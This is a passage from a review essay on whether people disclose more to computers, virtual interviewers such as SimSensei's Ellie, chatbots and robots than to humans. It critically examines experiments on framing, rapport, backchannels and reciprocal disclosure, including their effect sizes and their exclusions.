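Paper and computer forms both remove the interviewer, which is probably why computers had a much larger advantage over interviewers than over paper. A 2007 review by Tourangeau and Yan, cited by Gnambs and Kaspar, found that across seven studies people reported illicit drug use about 1.3 times as often when they answered on their own as when an interviewer asked. So a paper form filled out in private offers a good part of the advantage that researchers have credited to computers.

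A counseling-style agent brings back the interviewer as a character who asks questions aloud and appears to listen. Pickard, Roster and Chen (2016), in *Revealing sensitive information in personal interviews*, examined whether people find it easier to disclose to a human or to an avatar, and under what conditions. Pickard and Roster (2020), in *Using computer automated systems to conduct personal interviews*, then measured how much people disclosed. They randomly assigned 158 students to answer open-ended questions asked by a computer with no face on the screen, a human-like animated character, or a human interviewer. Trained judges rated how much each student disclosed, and the students rated their own disclosure.

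Students disclosed significantly more to the faceless computer than to the animated character and the human taken together. The difference between the animated character and the human was not significant. Pickard and Roster concluded that the mere presence of a human face can inhibit disclosure.

That may be right, but the experiment can't show that the character and the human were equivalent. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 53 students, enough to detect a difference of roughly half a standard deviation but often not a smaller one. There is also some older evidence that not every face inhibits people. Weisband and Kiesler mention an unpublished study by Kiesler, Sieff and Geary in which a small picture of the interviewer on the screen did not inhibit people the way a real interviewer's presence did. An animated character may have more effect than a still picture, though,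 because it seems to look back at the person.

This is a problem for SimSensei's design, which uses Ellie's face, nods and smiles to build rapport. If Pickard and Roster are right, that rapport would have to increase disclosure by enough to make up for the inhibiting effect of the face. The DeVault team's comparison of rapport scores doesn't show whether it does, because it had no faceless version of Ellie.

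In research described by the University of Otago (2021), people also said they preferred overall to disclose information to another human rather than to an avatar, though there was very little difference in preference for topics such as depression and anxiety. Julien Gross, one of the researchers, called this encouraging because New Zealand's mental health services have so little capacity. For his argument to hold, people only have to find an avatar roughly as acceptable as a human, since many patients would probably be on a waiting list otherwise.

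### Human conversation partners

People tend to disclose less about themselves to each other through a computer than face to face, according to *Reflecting on Connecting*, a meta-analysis by Ruppel and colleagues. The size of the difference depended on how researchers measured disclosure, whether they ran a survey or an experiment, and whether people communicated by text or video.

This result differs from the 0.62 that Weisband and Kiesler found in favor of the computer, but the computer plays a different part in the two kinds of study. In the form experiments it replaces the person who would have heard the answer, whereas in the studies that Ruppel's group combined it only carries messages between people. If screens and keyboards alone made people open up, computer-mediated conversation should also have produced more disclosure. It produced less, which suggests that the gain in the form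 experiments comes from the absence of a listener.

The purpose of talking matters too. A survey respondent who admits to shoplifting gets nothing in return, so any fear of judgment has a large effect. Someone who tells a friend about a divorce usually wants sympathy, which is easier to give in person, and the friend may confide something in return. Ellie, a pleasant interviewer who reveals nothing about herself, falls somewhere between a form and a friend, so it isn't obvious which body of research applies to her.

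Language models can now replace the friend as well. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert and colleagues (2026) found an advantage for the AI only when it was labelled as human. This result is about closeness, but it shows how much can depend on what people believe about their partner. The next section covers experiments that change only that belief.

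### Interviewers that use language models

The early computer interviews used fixed questions, so they could not show what happens when a program follows up on an answer as an interviewer would. *Can AI interview?* (2026) tested this directly by randomly assigning 41 university students to a text chat with either an AI interviewer or one of two human interviewers, who had some training but were not experts. The humans sat in an adjacent room and used the same chat window and interview guide as the AI. The students described a time when they had needed help with their studies and got it, and a time when they had needed help but not asked for it. They all knew whether they were talking to a person or a program.

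The AI collected about 65% more text per interview than the human interviewers, an average of 3,244 characters against 1,968, because it asked more questions in the same time. The median interview lasted just over 28 minutes in both groups, but the humans took about 39 seconds to read an answer and write the next question, while the AI took about 3. The AI therefore averaged 31 questions per interview and the humans 14. Individual answers were shorter with the AI (112 characters against 150), though this difference was not significant. These results don't suggest that students were more open with the AI. Warner Slack's thorough medical questionnaire also had the advantage of asking more questions in the 1960s.

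The answers were not noticeably better either. Two coders rated the specificity of a sample of them from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.6 for answers given to the AI and 3.8 for answers given to human interviewers. There were too few interviews to rule out an advantage for the humans of up to about 0.7 points.

Both groups had a button for skipping a question. Five of the 20 students who talked to the AI used it, 22 times in all, and none of the 21 who talked to a human did. The researchers offer three explanations: refusing a machine may be socially easier, students may have treated the AI interview more like a survey, or the AI's many follow-ups may have become repetitive. If the first explanation is correct, the lack of a human listener makes it easier to decline a question, though it may also make people readier to admit something embarrassing.

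Larger experiments have compared AI interviewers with ordinary web surveys. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026) randomly assigned 1,800 web survey participants, some of them to chatbots that asked them to elaborate on their answers. The chatbots drew more detailed and informative answers to open-ended questions but made the experience slightly worse for respondents. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* reports an experiment in which 2,243 American adults answered questions about immigration and trade tariffs. Some talked to a chatbot that could ask up to three follow-up questions, and others took a standard survey with multiple-choice questions or one generic open question. The chatbot got more information out of people but may also have influenced their opinions. An interviewer that changes opinions about tariffs could presumably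 also change how people describe their own marriage or mood, which would be a serious fault in a screening tool.

People seem fairly willing to accept these interviewers. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) knew they were talking to a machine and still rated it above the midpoint of the scale for friendliness, clarity, impartiality and motivation. They found the interview broadly comparable to a conventional survey, and more engaging in several respects. Typed and spoken interviews also produced different styles of answer, so results from text chats like the one with the 41 students may not hold for a talking character.

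None of these experiments dealt with the kind of thing people tell a counselor. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) comes closer, because its AI interviewer phoned people in two rounds of a survey that included questions about personal finances, crime and violence. In follow-up surveys, most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing these subjects with the AI as with a human interviewer. But that majority includes everyone who had no preference. Nobody in the first round and six people in the second said they were more comfortable with the AI. Because the question was about comfort, the answers don't show whether anyone revealed more about a debt or an assault.

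*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* recommends AI voice interviewers for sensitive topics such as money and sexuality, where people may be less candid with a human interviewer. It also recommends them when follow-up questions are not crucial and the study does not center on detecting and expressing emotion. A survey about income could meet all three conditions. An interview about trauma meets only the first, because it depends heavily on emotion and well-chosen follow-ups.

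Hiring research also suggests that more candor is not always a gain. Causal Map (2026), a company that writes about AI interviewing, cites a hiring study by Dukanovic and Krpan (2025) as a reminder that less social desirability bias can go together with weaker predictive validity. Applicants may polish their answers less for a machine, but those answers may be worse at predicting what the employer wants to predict.

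### Does the machine's advantage grow with the sensitivity of the topic?

Older research mostly found that using a computer has a larger effect on disclosure when questions are more sensitive. Weisband and Kiesler's effect for sensitive questions was about twice the effect for other questions. Gnambs and Kaspar measured each behavior's sensitivity by dividing the number of American adolescents in a large survey who left the question blank by the number who admitted to the behavior. The gap between computer and paper widened as this measure rose. Their model gave a ratio comparing computer with paper of 1.43 for less sensitive behaviors, such as smoking and drinking, and 1.63 for highly sensitive ones, such as using heroin or cocaine.

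The sensitivity measure implausibly ranks planning or attempting suicide as less sensitive than drinking alcohol. It ranks sexual abuse as highly sensitive, but the gap between computer and paper for sexual abuse was much smaller than the model predicted. A possible reason is that people hide drug use mainly because others might blame or punish them, and answering more privately reduces that risk. Someone who has suffered abuse may stay silent because it is painful to think about, and a computer doesn't make it less painful. If so, the advantage found in surveys of drug use may not extend to trauma, which was half of Ellie's subject matter.

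There is less evidence on chatbots and sensitive topics. *Sharing Secrets with Robots?*, a study of students by researchers at Coventry University, used four ways of delivering a survey, including a chatbot. Its preliminary data suggested that students told the chatbot more on the more sensitive topics.

*Self-Disclosure and AI Conversational Agents in Healthcare Contexts*, a meta-analysis presented at the International Communication Association's 2025 conference, narrowed 2,197 search results to 21 quantitative studies. It focuses on which factors contribute to people's disclosure to health agents and on the psychological outcomes that may follow. This is useful to someone designing an agent, but whether patients tell the agent more than they would tell a nurse is a separate question.

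The largest recent test of topic sensitivity found almost no effect. Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for health*, surveyed 1,388 Dutch adults from a representative panel. Each participant read two short scenarios, both about physical conditions or both about psychological ones, and imagined being the person in them. One condition in each pair was more sensitive than the other. In one physical scenario, a person with anemia has just seen a doctor and asks a chatbot some remaining questions. In one psychological scenario, a person with an eating disorder gives the chatbot a photograph of a psychologist's letter to summarize.

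Participants were not eager to share information such as medical data with the chatbot. Their willingness averaged 2.61 on a scale from 1 to 5 and did not differ significantly by the type of condition or its sensitivity. They were slightly less inclined to use a chatbot at all for the more sensitive conditions (2.75 against 2.83). Willingness to disclose was much more strongly related to their opinion of chatbots. It was about 0.45 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in perceived benefits, and about 0.15 lower for each standard deviation increase in perceived risks.

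This doesn't necessarily conflict with the older findings, because Beets and colleagues measured willingness to tell a chatbot, while the meta-analyses measured the difference between a computer and something else. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of people would discuss anemia with a chatbot and 80% with a nurse, while 78% would discuss an eating disorder with a chatbot and only 50% with a nurse. A topic's sensitivity would then barely affect what people tell the chatbot but would greatly increase its advantage over the nurse. Beets and colleagues didn't compare the chatbot with a nurse or paper form, so they couldn't observe such an advantage.

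The scenarios also left little to disclose, because the imagined patient had already told a doctor or psychologist about the condition and only had to decide whether to tell a chatbot as well. People making that decision are likely to worry more about leaks and bad advice than about embarrassment. Their hypothetical answers may not be a good guide to what someone who has never told anyone about an eating disorder would type.

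## The belief that no one is listening

Someone who answers a computer instead of an interviewer is usually alone in the room, assumes that nobody is listening, and has nobody to warm to. Most comparisons of computers with interviewers change all three conditions at once, so they can't show which one makes people franker. The SimSensei team tried to separate these influences in an experiment. Journalists covered it widely, but several reported a result the team did not find.

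### Presence, belief and rapport

*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes three influences on how honestly people answer an interviewer. "Mere presence" is having another person in the room, "mere belief" is thinking that someone, in the room or elsewhere, is observing and judging the answers as they are given, and the third is rapport with the interviewer. The team expected presence and belief to make people guarded and rapport to make them open.

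People usually believe someone is listening when another person is present, but an interviewer can separate the two. Gratch and colleagues describe a technique from drug-use surveys in which the interviewer asks a question aloud and the respondent writes the answer on a sheet that goes into a sealed envelope. People respond more honestly this way, even though the interviewer stays in the room. They know that somebody will eventually open the envelope, so they seem to mind most when a person is forming an opinion of them on the spot. The situation is reversed when two people type to each other from separate rooms, because each is alone but the other reads every word.

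A form that people fill in alone removes both the listener and the belief that someone is listening, but it also removes any chance of rapport. Gratch and colleagues hoped that a virtual human would keep the rapport.

| Kind of interview | Another person in the room | Belief that someone is observing | Rapport possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Form completed alone | No | No | No |
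| Ellie, described as a person's puppet | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ellie, described as automatic | No | No | Yes |

The experiment compared the last two rows, which differ only in the belief.

### Two descriptions of the same character

The team recruited 239 adults through Craigslist and randomly gave each of them one of two descriptions of Ellie. Researchers call such a description a frame, whether or not it is true. In the computer frame, the experimenter explained that Ellie used artificial intelligence, with a speech recognizer to understand people and "a complex series of equations" to choose her replies. In the human frame, the experimenter said that Ellie was "like a puppet" and that a colleague in another room would see and hear the participant on a screen and choose from a set of recorded questions and responses. The experimenter told both groups that nobody else would be in the room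 and that the arrangement preserved their anonymity.

Some participants who heard each description talked to the automated Ellie, and others talked to the version hidden people operated. This made four groups, including one in which participants thought they were alone with a program while operators listened next door. The operators were not supposed to know which description a participant had heard, so that they couldn't treat the groups differently. The team dropped 21 sessions in which the operators found out.

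After the interview, participants rated how much they had feared that the interviewer would notice their shortcomings or disapprove of them. Another questionnaire measured impression management and, separately, self-deception, meaning flattering beliefs that people sincerely hold about themselves. Participants also rated the system's usability from 0 to 100. On every measure, a higher score means more of what was measured.

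| Average score | Heard "computer" | Heard "human" | Operators in control | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of negative evaluation | 16.54 | 18.61 | 17.19 | 17.95 |
| Impression management | 56.29 | 59.76 | 57.68 | 58.38 |
| Self-deception | 66.72 | 68.59 | 69.03 | 66.29 |
| Usability | 72.46 | 68.54 | 73.85 | 67.16 |

People who thought that Ellie was a program reported less fear and less impression management. Self-deception did not differ significantly between the groups, which makes sense, because privacy is no reason for people to change what they honestly believe about themselves. Participants' remarks afterward fit the scores. One who had heard about the colleague next door complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." Another, who thought Ellie was a program, said that a human would have been judgmental.

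Who actually controlled Ellie significantly affected only usability, which was better with the operators. Gratch and colleagues found this encouraging for unfinished systems, because the automated Ellie made more mistakes without frightening people more. That is plausible, but the estimates are imprecise. Given the standard errors, fear could have been up to about 2.6 points higher with the automated Ellie, which is more than the 2.07-point difference between the two descriptions.

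The claim that only the belief changed also depends on rapport being the same in both groups. Gratch and colleagues treated rapport as constant because both groups met the same character with the same manner, but they report no measurement of it. A participant who thinks a person chose the words "I'm sorry to hear that" may well feel differently about them.

### What observers saw

Questionnaires show how people felt about disclosing, and Gratch and colleagues acknowledged that they had no objective measure of how much people disclosed. A journal article on the same experiment, led by Gale Lucas and also published in 2014, added two measures that don't rely on self-reports. According to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, an outside observer noted people's responses to sensitive questions, such as how close they were to their family, and judged how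 willing they were to disclose. The researchers also analyzed video of people's faces. Those who thought no human was watching seemed more willing to disclose and showed more intense sadness.

The questions gave participants reason to be sad. *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* (Abrams, 2014) lists two, one about something they felt guilty about and one about an event they would like to erase from memory.

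The finding about sadness is particularly relevant to SimSensei because the camera has less to measure if patients hide sadness from a person they think is watching. The observer's ratings are harder to interpret, since someone can seem forthcoming and still leave out the most important thing, and rating willingness doesn't involve checking answers against a record. Pacific Standard and Abrams both wrote that people were more honest, which these measures can't establish.

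### The size of the effect

Gratch and colleagues give the effect on fear as d = 0.75, but their other figures imply something much smaller. They also report F = 4.90 with 130 degrees of freedom. F compares the difference between group averages with the spread within the groups, and the degrees of freedom (df) here are the number of people analyzed minus the four combinations. For two groups of similar size,

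d ≈ 2 × √(F / df) = 2 × √(4.90 / 130) ≈ 0.39

The same formula gives 0.30 and 0.52 for the two differences in usability, which match the values Gratch and colleagues report. For impression management it gives 0.33, while they report 0.37. The averages and standard errors for fear also reproduce the F value, so the reported d of 0.75 for fear is most likely a mistake. With a d of 0.39, the average person who believed they were talking to a program was less afraid than about 65% of the people who believed there was a hidden colleague. A d of 0.75 would make that about 77%. The corrected 0.39 is close to the 0.33 that Weisband and Kiesler found for computer forms.

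The evidence on impression management is borderline. F was 3.88, just below the value of about 3.91 needed for significance at the usual 5% level with 141 degrees of freedom. Gratch and colleagues rounded the probability to 0.05 and marked the difference as significant.

The exclusions are a bigger concern. After the interview, participants had to say whether a computer or a human had controlled Ellie, and the team removed those whose answer didn't match what the experimenter had told them. Excluding the 21 sessions with informed operators left 218 people, and 64 of them (29%) failed this check because they didn't believe or didn't remember what they had been told. From the remaining 154, the team removed nine sessions in which the automated system had failed. Another 11 people had not completed the fear questionnaire, which left 134 for that comparison.

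Random assignment makes groups alike on average, but removing people afterward for a reason connected with the treatment can undo that. Suppose, with invented figures, that the description of Ellie has no effect and that average fear is 17.6 in both groups. Suppose also that 30% of the people told that a person controls Ellie are relaxed types, with an average fear of 14, who decide that Ellie is obviously a program. Removing them raises their group's average to (17.6 − 0.3 × 14) / 0.7, or about 19.1. If the people removed from the other group are typical of it, that group's average stays at 17.6, and the groups differ by about 1.5 points even though the description had no effect.

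The team wanted to know what the belief does, so it excluded people who didn't hold it. But comparing all participants in their randomly assigned groups would have shown whether the result holds without the exclusions. It would also have shown the effect of what people are told, which is more useful in practice because a clinic controls what it tells patients about a program but not what they believe.

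### The missing human interviewer

Nobody in the experiment talked to a person face to face. In the human frame, participants thought a stranger was watching them through a camera and could speak only through recordings. This is an unusual way to talk to someone, and probably worse than talking to a good counselor.

The publicity often ignored this. Abrams wrote for the university that patients were more willing to disclose personal information to virtual humans than to actual ones. *Pacific Standard Features ICT Findings Showing People Disclose More* (2014), from the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, made the comparison with "an actual human health professional". Hatmaker, in *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*, wrote that people were far more likely to confide in a virtual human than in a real one. New Statesman got the comparison right but reported that everyone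 had talked to the automated Ellie, although operators had controlled her for 57 of the 154 people who passed the check. Lucas was more careful. In the institute's *Psychology Today Features Study Suggesting People Disclose More to Virtual Humans* (2014), she attributes the increase to people's feeling that their responses are "not currently being observed".

The project did include interviews by humans, and they don't support the headlines. Faust and Artstein's *People hesitate more, talk less to virtual interviewers than to human interviewers* compares 74 of these with 183 interviews in which operators controlled Ellie. The median participant said 4,432 words to a human interviewer and 1,297 to Ellie, or about 23 minutes of speech compared with 7. People also said "uh", "um" or "mm" almost twice as often with Ellie, 46 times per thousand words compared with 26.

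Much of the difference in length comes from the setup. Ellie's operators eventually ran out of things for her to say, while a human interviewer could keep following up. The human interviewers had seen participants' questionnaire results beforehand and asked distressed people more questions. So neither these figures nor the experiment shows whether people are more open with humans or with virtual agents. Pickard and Roster's randomized comparison showed no significant difference between human and animated interviewers.

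Before most rounds of the Ellie interviews, participants heard one of the two descriptions, chosen at random. Faust and Artstein found no difference between the groups in how much people said or how often they hesitated. Combined with the 2014 results, this suggests that thinking nobody is listening makes people less afraid and more willing to disclose without making them talk more. They may use the same number of words to say something more personal.

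### When people open up more to a "human"

In other experiments, people have responded better to a partner they believed was human. In *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues, 2025), 22 adults chatted twice with the same program, introduced in random order as "Chatbot D12" and as "Sam", a human research assistant. Both times it followed the same script, with questions about health, work, social life and personal goals. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people wrote more to Sam, felt they had disclosed more, and found the conversation more comforting.

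Most of them suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. Guy Laban, one of the researchers, concluded that the name and introduction were enough to bring out people's social habits, whether or not they believed the story. People who met both Sam and D12 may instead have guessed what the researchers expected and gone along with it. The results were also mixed, as people used more emotional language with D12, both positive and negative, and rated it as slightly friendlier. With only 22 participants and fairly harmless questions, this experiment does little to undermine the SimSensei result, but it gives reason to doubt that the machine label always helps.

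The larger experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, is stronger evidence. German university students and a partner exchanged written answers to intimate questions, such as what they value most in a friendship or what their most treasured memory is. The students then rated their closeness to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles with increasing overlap. The partner's answers had been written in advance, some by other students and the rest by PaLM 2, a Google language model, so the researchers could present either kind as coming from a human or an AI.

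Students who thought their partner was human felt closer to the partner after reading the AI's answers than after reading real students' answers (4.48 against 3.85). The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships, and people felt closer to partners who used more of these words. Students also used slightly more of them when replying to the AI, which they believed was another student.

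Among 334 students who answered the intimate questions, labeling the partner as an AI lowered closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, whoever had written the partner's answers. It also shortened the students' answers from an average of 198 words to 182. But the score for personal and emotional language was 34.1 under both labels, so the AI label seems to have made students put in less effort without making them more reserved. However, word counts can't show whether a student was confessing something or sharing a fond memory.

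Kleinert and colleagues' title limits the AI's advantage to cases when people took it for a human, but the evidence for this limit is weak. The gap between the AI's and the students' answers did not differ significantly between the human and AI labels, so the AI may have kept some of its advantage when labeled as an AI. The researchers also excluded anyone with mental health problems or in psychotherapy, the people for whom a program like SimSensei would be most useful.

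### Fear of judgment and the wish for a listener

These experiments may be consistent with each other if people deciding whether to confide weigh the benefit of a listener who may understand and care against the risk that the listener will think less of them. Both are probably smaller with a machine. With invented scores, telling a person about a hobby might have a benefit of 3 and a risk of 1, while telling a machine might have a benefit of 1 and no risk. Telling the person is better, with a net score of 2 against 1. For someone who has stolen from their employer, telling a person might have a benefit of 5 and a risk of 8, while telling a machine might have a benefit of 2 and a risk of 1. Telling the machine is then better, with a net score of 1 against −3.

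By this reasoning, the machine label should help most with subjects people are ashamed of, such as the guilt and regret Ellie asks about. The human label should help most with goals, friendships and happy memories, where people have little to hide and want an interested listener. Grief probably belongs with the second group. A widow may find it hard to talk about her husband's death, but she is rarely ashamed of it, and sympathy from a program may mean little to her.

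The three experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this. Ellie's supposed operator was a silent observer, while Sam and the German students' partners were people to talk with. Ellie's participants spoke aloud in front of a laboratory camera, and the others typed online, where a stranger is less intimidating. The SimSensei interviews also took place more than a decade before the newer experiments, and people's ideas about what computers do with their words have changed since then. A proper test would give the same program both labels and ask about topics ranging from harmless to shameful, which none of the three experiments did. Kleinert and colleagues compared small talk with intimate questions, but only under the human label. Ho, Hancock and Miner's 2018 experiment also varied whether people believed their partner was a chatbot or a person, though mainly to find out whether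 confiding made them feel better.

### Telling people that the chatbot will forget

The belief that nobody is listening now may matter less if people think the machine is keeping a record. People sometimes tell a stranger on a train things they would never tell a colleague, partly because they will never see the stranger again. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, tested whether a chatbot could have the same advantage. They randomly assigned 127 American adults to a chatbot that introduced itself either as a stranger who would forget the conversation or as a companion who would remember it. Everyone had two short chats about a day apart, one about hobbies and interests and the other about loneliness, lost relationships and the difficulty of making friends.

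People were more comfortable talking about loneliness to the forgetful chatbot, but only if that was the subject of their first chat. Their comfort then averaged 5.92 out of 7, against 5.20 with the chatbot that would remember (d ≈ 0.59). When they had already chatted about hobbies, the difference was small and not significant (6.04 against 5.87). These people also enjoyed the second conversation more with the remembering chatbot and were keener to continue with it. Some of them said that books and music had been a safe way to get to know it.

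This order matches Altman and Taylor's social penetration theory, in which people discuss safe topics before painful ones. A one-time screening interview can't spend a day on hobbies first, so the forgetful version may suit it better, but a screening interview is useful only if someone keeps the results.

Greater comfort did not measurably increase disclosure. People wrote an average of 84 words to the forgetful chatbot and 71 to the other, a difference that could be due to chance. They rated their own honesty at an average of 6.58 and 6.45 out of 7, respectively, which left little room for improvement. Some participants nevertheless said they shared more because the chatbot promised to forget. "It wouldn't remember anything so I YOLO'd and shared personal info," one wrote.

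The experiment can't show how much of this was due to memory. The forgetful chatbot also called itself a stranger and said that forgetting would help it stay free of judgment, so people may have responded to that reassurance. Every version of the chatbot mentioned memory, so the promise to forget could have raised comfort, or the promise to remember could equally have lowered it. One participant with the remembering chatbot thought that it was "just harvesting some info". The promise to forget also raised expectations. Another participant was told the chat would not be saved, then got broad questions about their interests, and complained that none of it was anything like a secret.

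The promise was also not quite true. Cox and colleagues kept the messages from both chatbots to fix technical problems and count words, although they did not read them. In the SimSensei experiment, human operators were listening to some of the people who thought they were alone with a program. What researchers and companies owe people who confide under a mistaken belief in privacy is a question of consent, regardless of whether that belief leads people to disclose more.

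### Why people expect a machine not to judge

Many participants in the studies by the SimSensei team and by Cox and colleagues already believed that a computer is less judgmental than a person. Researchers have explained this belief in several ways.

One explanation is that no one seems to be listening when people talk to a computer. Gratch and colleagues quote Weisband and Kiesler's suggestion that people have an "illusion of privacy" and feel that their responses disappear into the computer. If so, the machine's own qualities hardly matter, and a sealed envelope would work just as well. The machine's advantage should also vanish when people learn that a clinician will read the transcript, unless they mind a later reader less than a present listener, as the envelope technique suggests.

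*Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025), a short review of research on conversational programs, describes another explanation, the "machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim found in 2019 that the more strongly people held this belief, the more likely they were to give personal information to a conversational program. This explanation depends on trust in the machine itself, so news of a leak could remove the machine's advantage even for a user who is sure that nobody is listening.

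Other people reason that a machine has no feelings and so can't disapprove of them. One of Cox and colleagues' participants felt comfortable because the chatbot wasn't a real person and "can't really judge me". Another was glad not to burden someone who had their own problems, and a third liked knowing that the conversation would not become gossip among mutual acquaintances. But a program without feelings can't care about the user either, and several participants said that this kept them from feeling close to it. Language models that sound warm and attentive may weaken both reactions, since people who come to see the program as having feelings may also start to worry about its opinion.

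A related explanation is social presence, the sense that somebody is there. Cox links a stronger sense of presence to a stronger feeling of being judged, and cites Pickard and Roster's finding that people were more likely to disclose shame to a voice without a body than to an animated character or a human interviewer. Cox also acknowledges that studies of social presence have conflicting results. This explanation is the least favorable to Ellie, who is meant to seem present. Gratch and colleagues accepted that a virtual human might lead to more impression management than a plain questionnaire, but they did not test this.

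They also cite a 2013 doctoral dissertation by Laura Vardoulakis, who followed patients using health-tracking systems over time. Patients who dealt with a virtual human increasingly gave answers that made them look good, while those using a text-based system did so less and less. The SimSensei team measured fear and impression management only once, right after a first meeting with Ellie. A patient who sees the same character every month may come to care about making a good impression.

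## Rapport: how an agent's manner draws people out

The SimSensei team gave Ellie her nods, smiles and sympathetic remarks because it expected rapport to make people more open. *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, 1990) provides the theory behind many such agents. It holds that two people in rapport pay attention to each other, show positive feeling and coordinate their movements. A program can imitate this by looking at the speaker, nodding and shifting its posture at the right time, without understanding what the person says. Some agents also make small talk or reveal something about themselves first. Experiments have often found that people rate agents with these habits more highly, but the evidence that people tell them more is weaker.

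### Nods and murmurs

The Rapport Agent, an earlier character from the same university as Ellie, responds to how a person speaks and moves but ignores what they say. A program analyzes the pitch and loudness of the speech for patterns that usually come before a listener's response, and the character nods when the program detects one. A camera tracks the speaker's head so that the character can also copy nods and changes of posture.

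In *Creating Rapport with Virtual Agents* (2007), Gratch, Wang and colleagues tested whether the timing of these movements matters or only their number. Speakers watched clips from a training video about sexual harassment at work and retold the stories to one of four listeners. One was a person in the same room, and another was a character that copied a hidden person's head movements and posture. The other two were the Rapport Agent and the same character replaying the movements it had made for an earlier speaker. The replay had about as many nods, but they were unrelated to what the current speaker was doing. The researchers told everyone who saw a character that it represented a human listener.

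| Listener | Speakers | Rapport (0 to 8) | Trustworthiness (0 to 7) | Words spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the room | 20 | 5.53 | 4.89 | 319 |
| Character copying a hidden person | 20 | 4.46 | 4.40 | 353 |
| Rapport Agent | 24 | 5.04 | 3.65 | 345 |
| Replayed movements | 24 | 4.79 | 4.56 | 403 |

Gratch and colleagues concluded that the Rapport Agent was as good as a human listener at creating rapport, because the rapport scores for the two did not differ significantly. With groups this small, the agent could have been noticeably worse. Speakers trusted it significantly less than they trusted the person.

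To isolate the effect of timing, the team compared 12 people who had talked to the Rapport Agent with 12 who had seen replayed movements. The people who saw the replay used more words (459 against 299) and said "um" and similar fillers more often (6.1 times a minute against 3.8). Good timing therefore made speech shorter and smoother. But across the full groups of 24, the number of fillers hardly differed (14.0 against 13.1 per person), so the result depends on a small subset. The task also involved no self-disclosure, because people were describing what had happened to someone else.

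Other evidence on timing is mixed. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (Chiang, Laban and Gunes, 2025) cites an analysis of 1,656 conversations between people, in which backchannels and very fast replies were most common just before a change of topic, and topics tended to become more personal over time. The listener's attention may have encouraged the speaker, or people may listen more closely when a conversation is going well. In an experiment with Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, however, backchannels at nearly random moments still led people to disclose more and feel more supported.

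A newer experiment, *A Robot That Listens* (Tran, Cha and Jeong, 2025), did use personal questions. A robot with an animated face asked 60 adults nine questions, from whether they would like to be famous to their most terrible memory. For a third of the participants, the robot only asked the questions. For another third, it also gave backchannels that matched the mood of the answer, such as "oh no..." or "oh wow!". A language model judged the mood, and the robot waited for a 0.8-second pause after at least 1.5 seconds of speech before giving one. For the last third, the robot also practiced active listening, which means restating what the speaker has said and acknowledging the feelings in it. The language model wrote these replies, which averaged 28 words, and was instructed not to judge or ask anything.

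The researchers then had a language model score, from 1 to 3, how much information, thought and feeling each answer revealed, after checking a sample of its scores against those of two human raters. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the robot's manner had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | Questions only | With backchannels | With backchannels and active listening | p |
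|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well the robot listened (average, out of 4) | 2.45 | 2.60 | 3.40 | < 0.001 |
| Amount said (median) | 249 | 499.5 | 625.5 | 0.02 |
| Information revealed (median) | 2.00 | 2.33 | 2.29 | 0.056 |
| Thoughts revealed (median) | 2.00 | 2.11 | 2.06 | 0.50 |
| Feelings revealed (median) | 1.44 | 1.62 | 1.76 | 0.15 |

People thought the active-listening robot listened better, and they said about two and a half times as much to it as to the robot that only asked questions. But the main tests showed no significant difference in how much they revealed. People also didn't find the active-listening robot significantly more empathetic or feel significantly closer to it. The median closeness was 2 out of 7 for all three robots.

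Tran and colleagues nevertheless concluded that active listening brought out deeper disclosure. They relied on a second analysis, which tested whether scores rose steadily from the plainest robot to the most attentive one. It found such a trend for information (p = 0.049) and feelings (p = 0.046), but not for thoughts. Both results are only just significant, and testing three kinds of disclosure made it more likely that one would reach significance by chance. For information, the median was also slightly lower with active listening than with backchannels alone. The study may have been too small to detect a modest effect, so it leaves open whether attentive listening deepens disclosure.

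One participant praised the active listener because "it was asking insightful questions", although everyone had heard the same nine scripted questions. The listener's replies seem to have made the questions sound more thoughtful, much as patients in Weizenbaum's example would assume that a therapist had a reason for asking about boats.

### When the machine goes first

When one person reveals something private, the other usually feels that they should reveal something about equally intimate. Nass and Moon (2000) argue in *Machines and Mindlessness* that this custom is relevant to computers too, even though a program has no private life to reveal. They review experiments in which people applied social rules and expectations to computers, including gender stereotypes. They attribute this to mindlessness, meaning that people follow a familiar script without asking whether it fits, so they can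 treat a computer like a person without believing that it is one. In another experiment in this tradition, people gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different computer.

The theory predicts that a computer that "reveals" something about itself will get more intimate answers in return. Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, tested this with a text-only computer. It asked questions ranging from casual to very intimate, and in some versions it introduced them with facts about itself. In the comparison version, it introduced each question with a neutral description of similar length. People were more likely to give intimate information when the computer had disclosed something first and when the questions became intimate gradually. They also liked the disclosing computer more. Moon's subject was marketing, and a company could use the same exchange to collect data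 from customers.

Kang and Gratch (2014), in *Exploring users' social responses to computer counseling interviewers' behavior*, applied the technique to a simulated counseling interview. The 171 participants each answered ten questions, beginning with their age and ending with the last time they were sexually aroused. One group heard the interviewer say something about itself before every question. Before asking what made people furious, for example, it said that it was furious when people treated it as a mere machine. A second group heard it talk about itself before the first three questions only, and a third heard only neutral introductions. The researchers also varied whether the interviewer was a character that nodded at suitable moments, a character that never nodded, or a voice alone.

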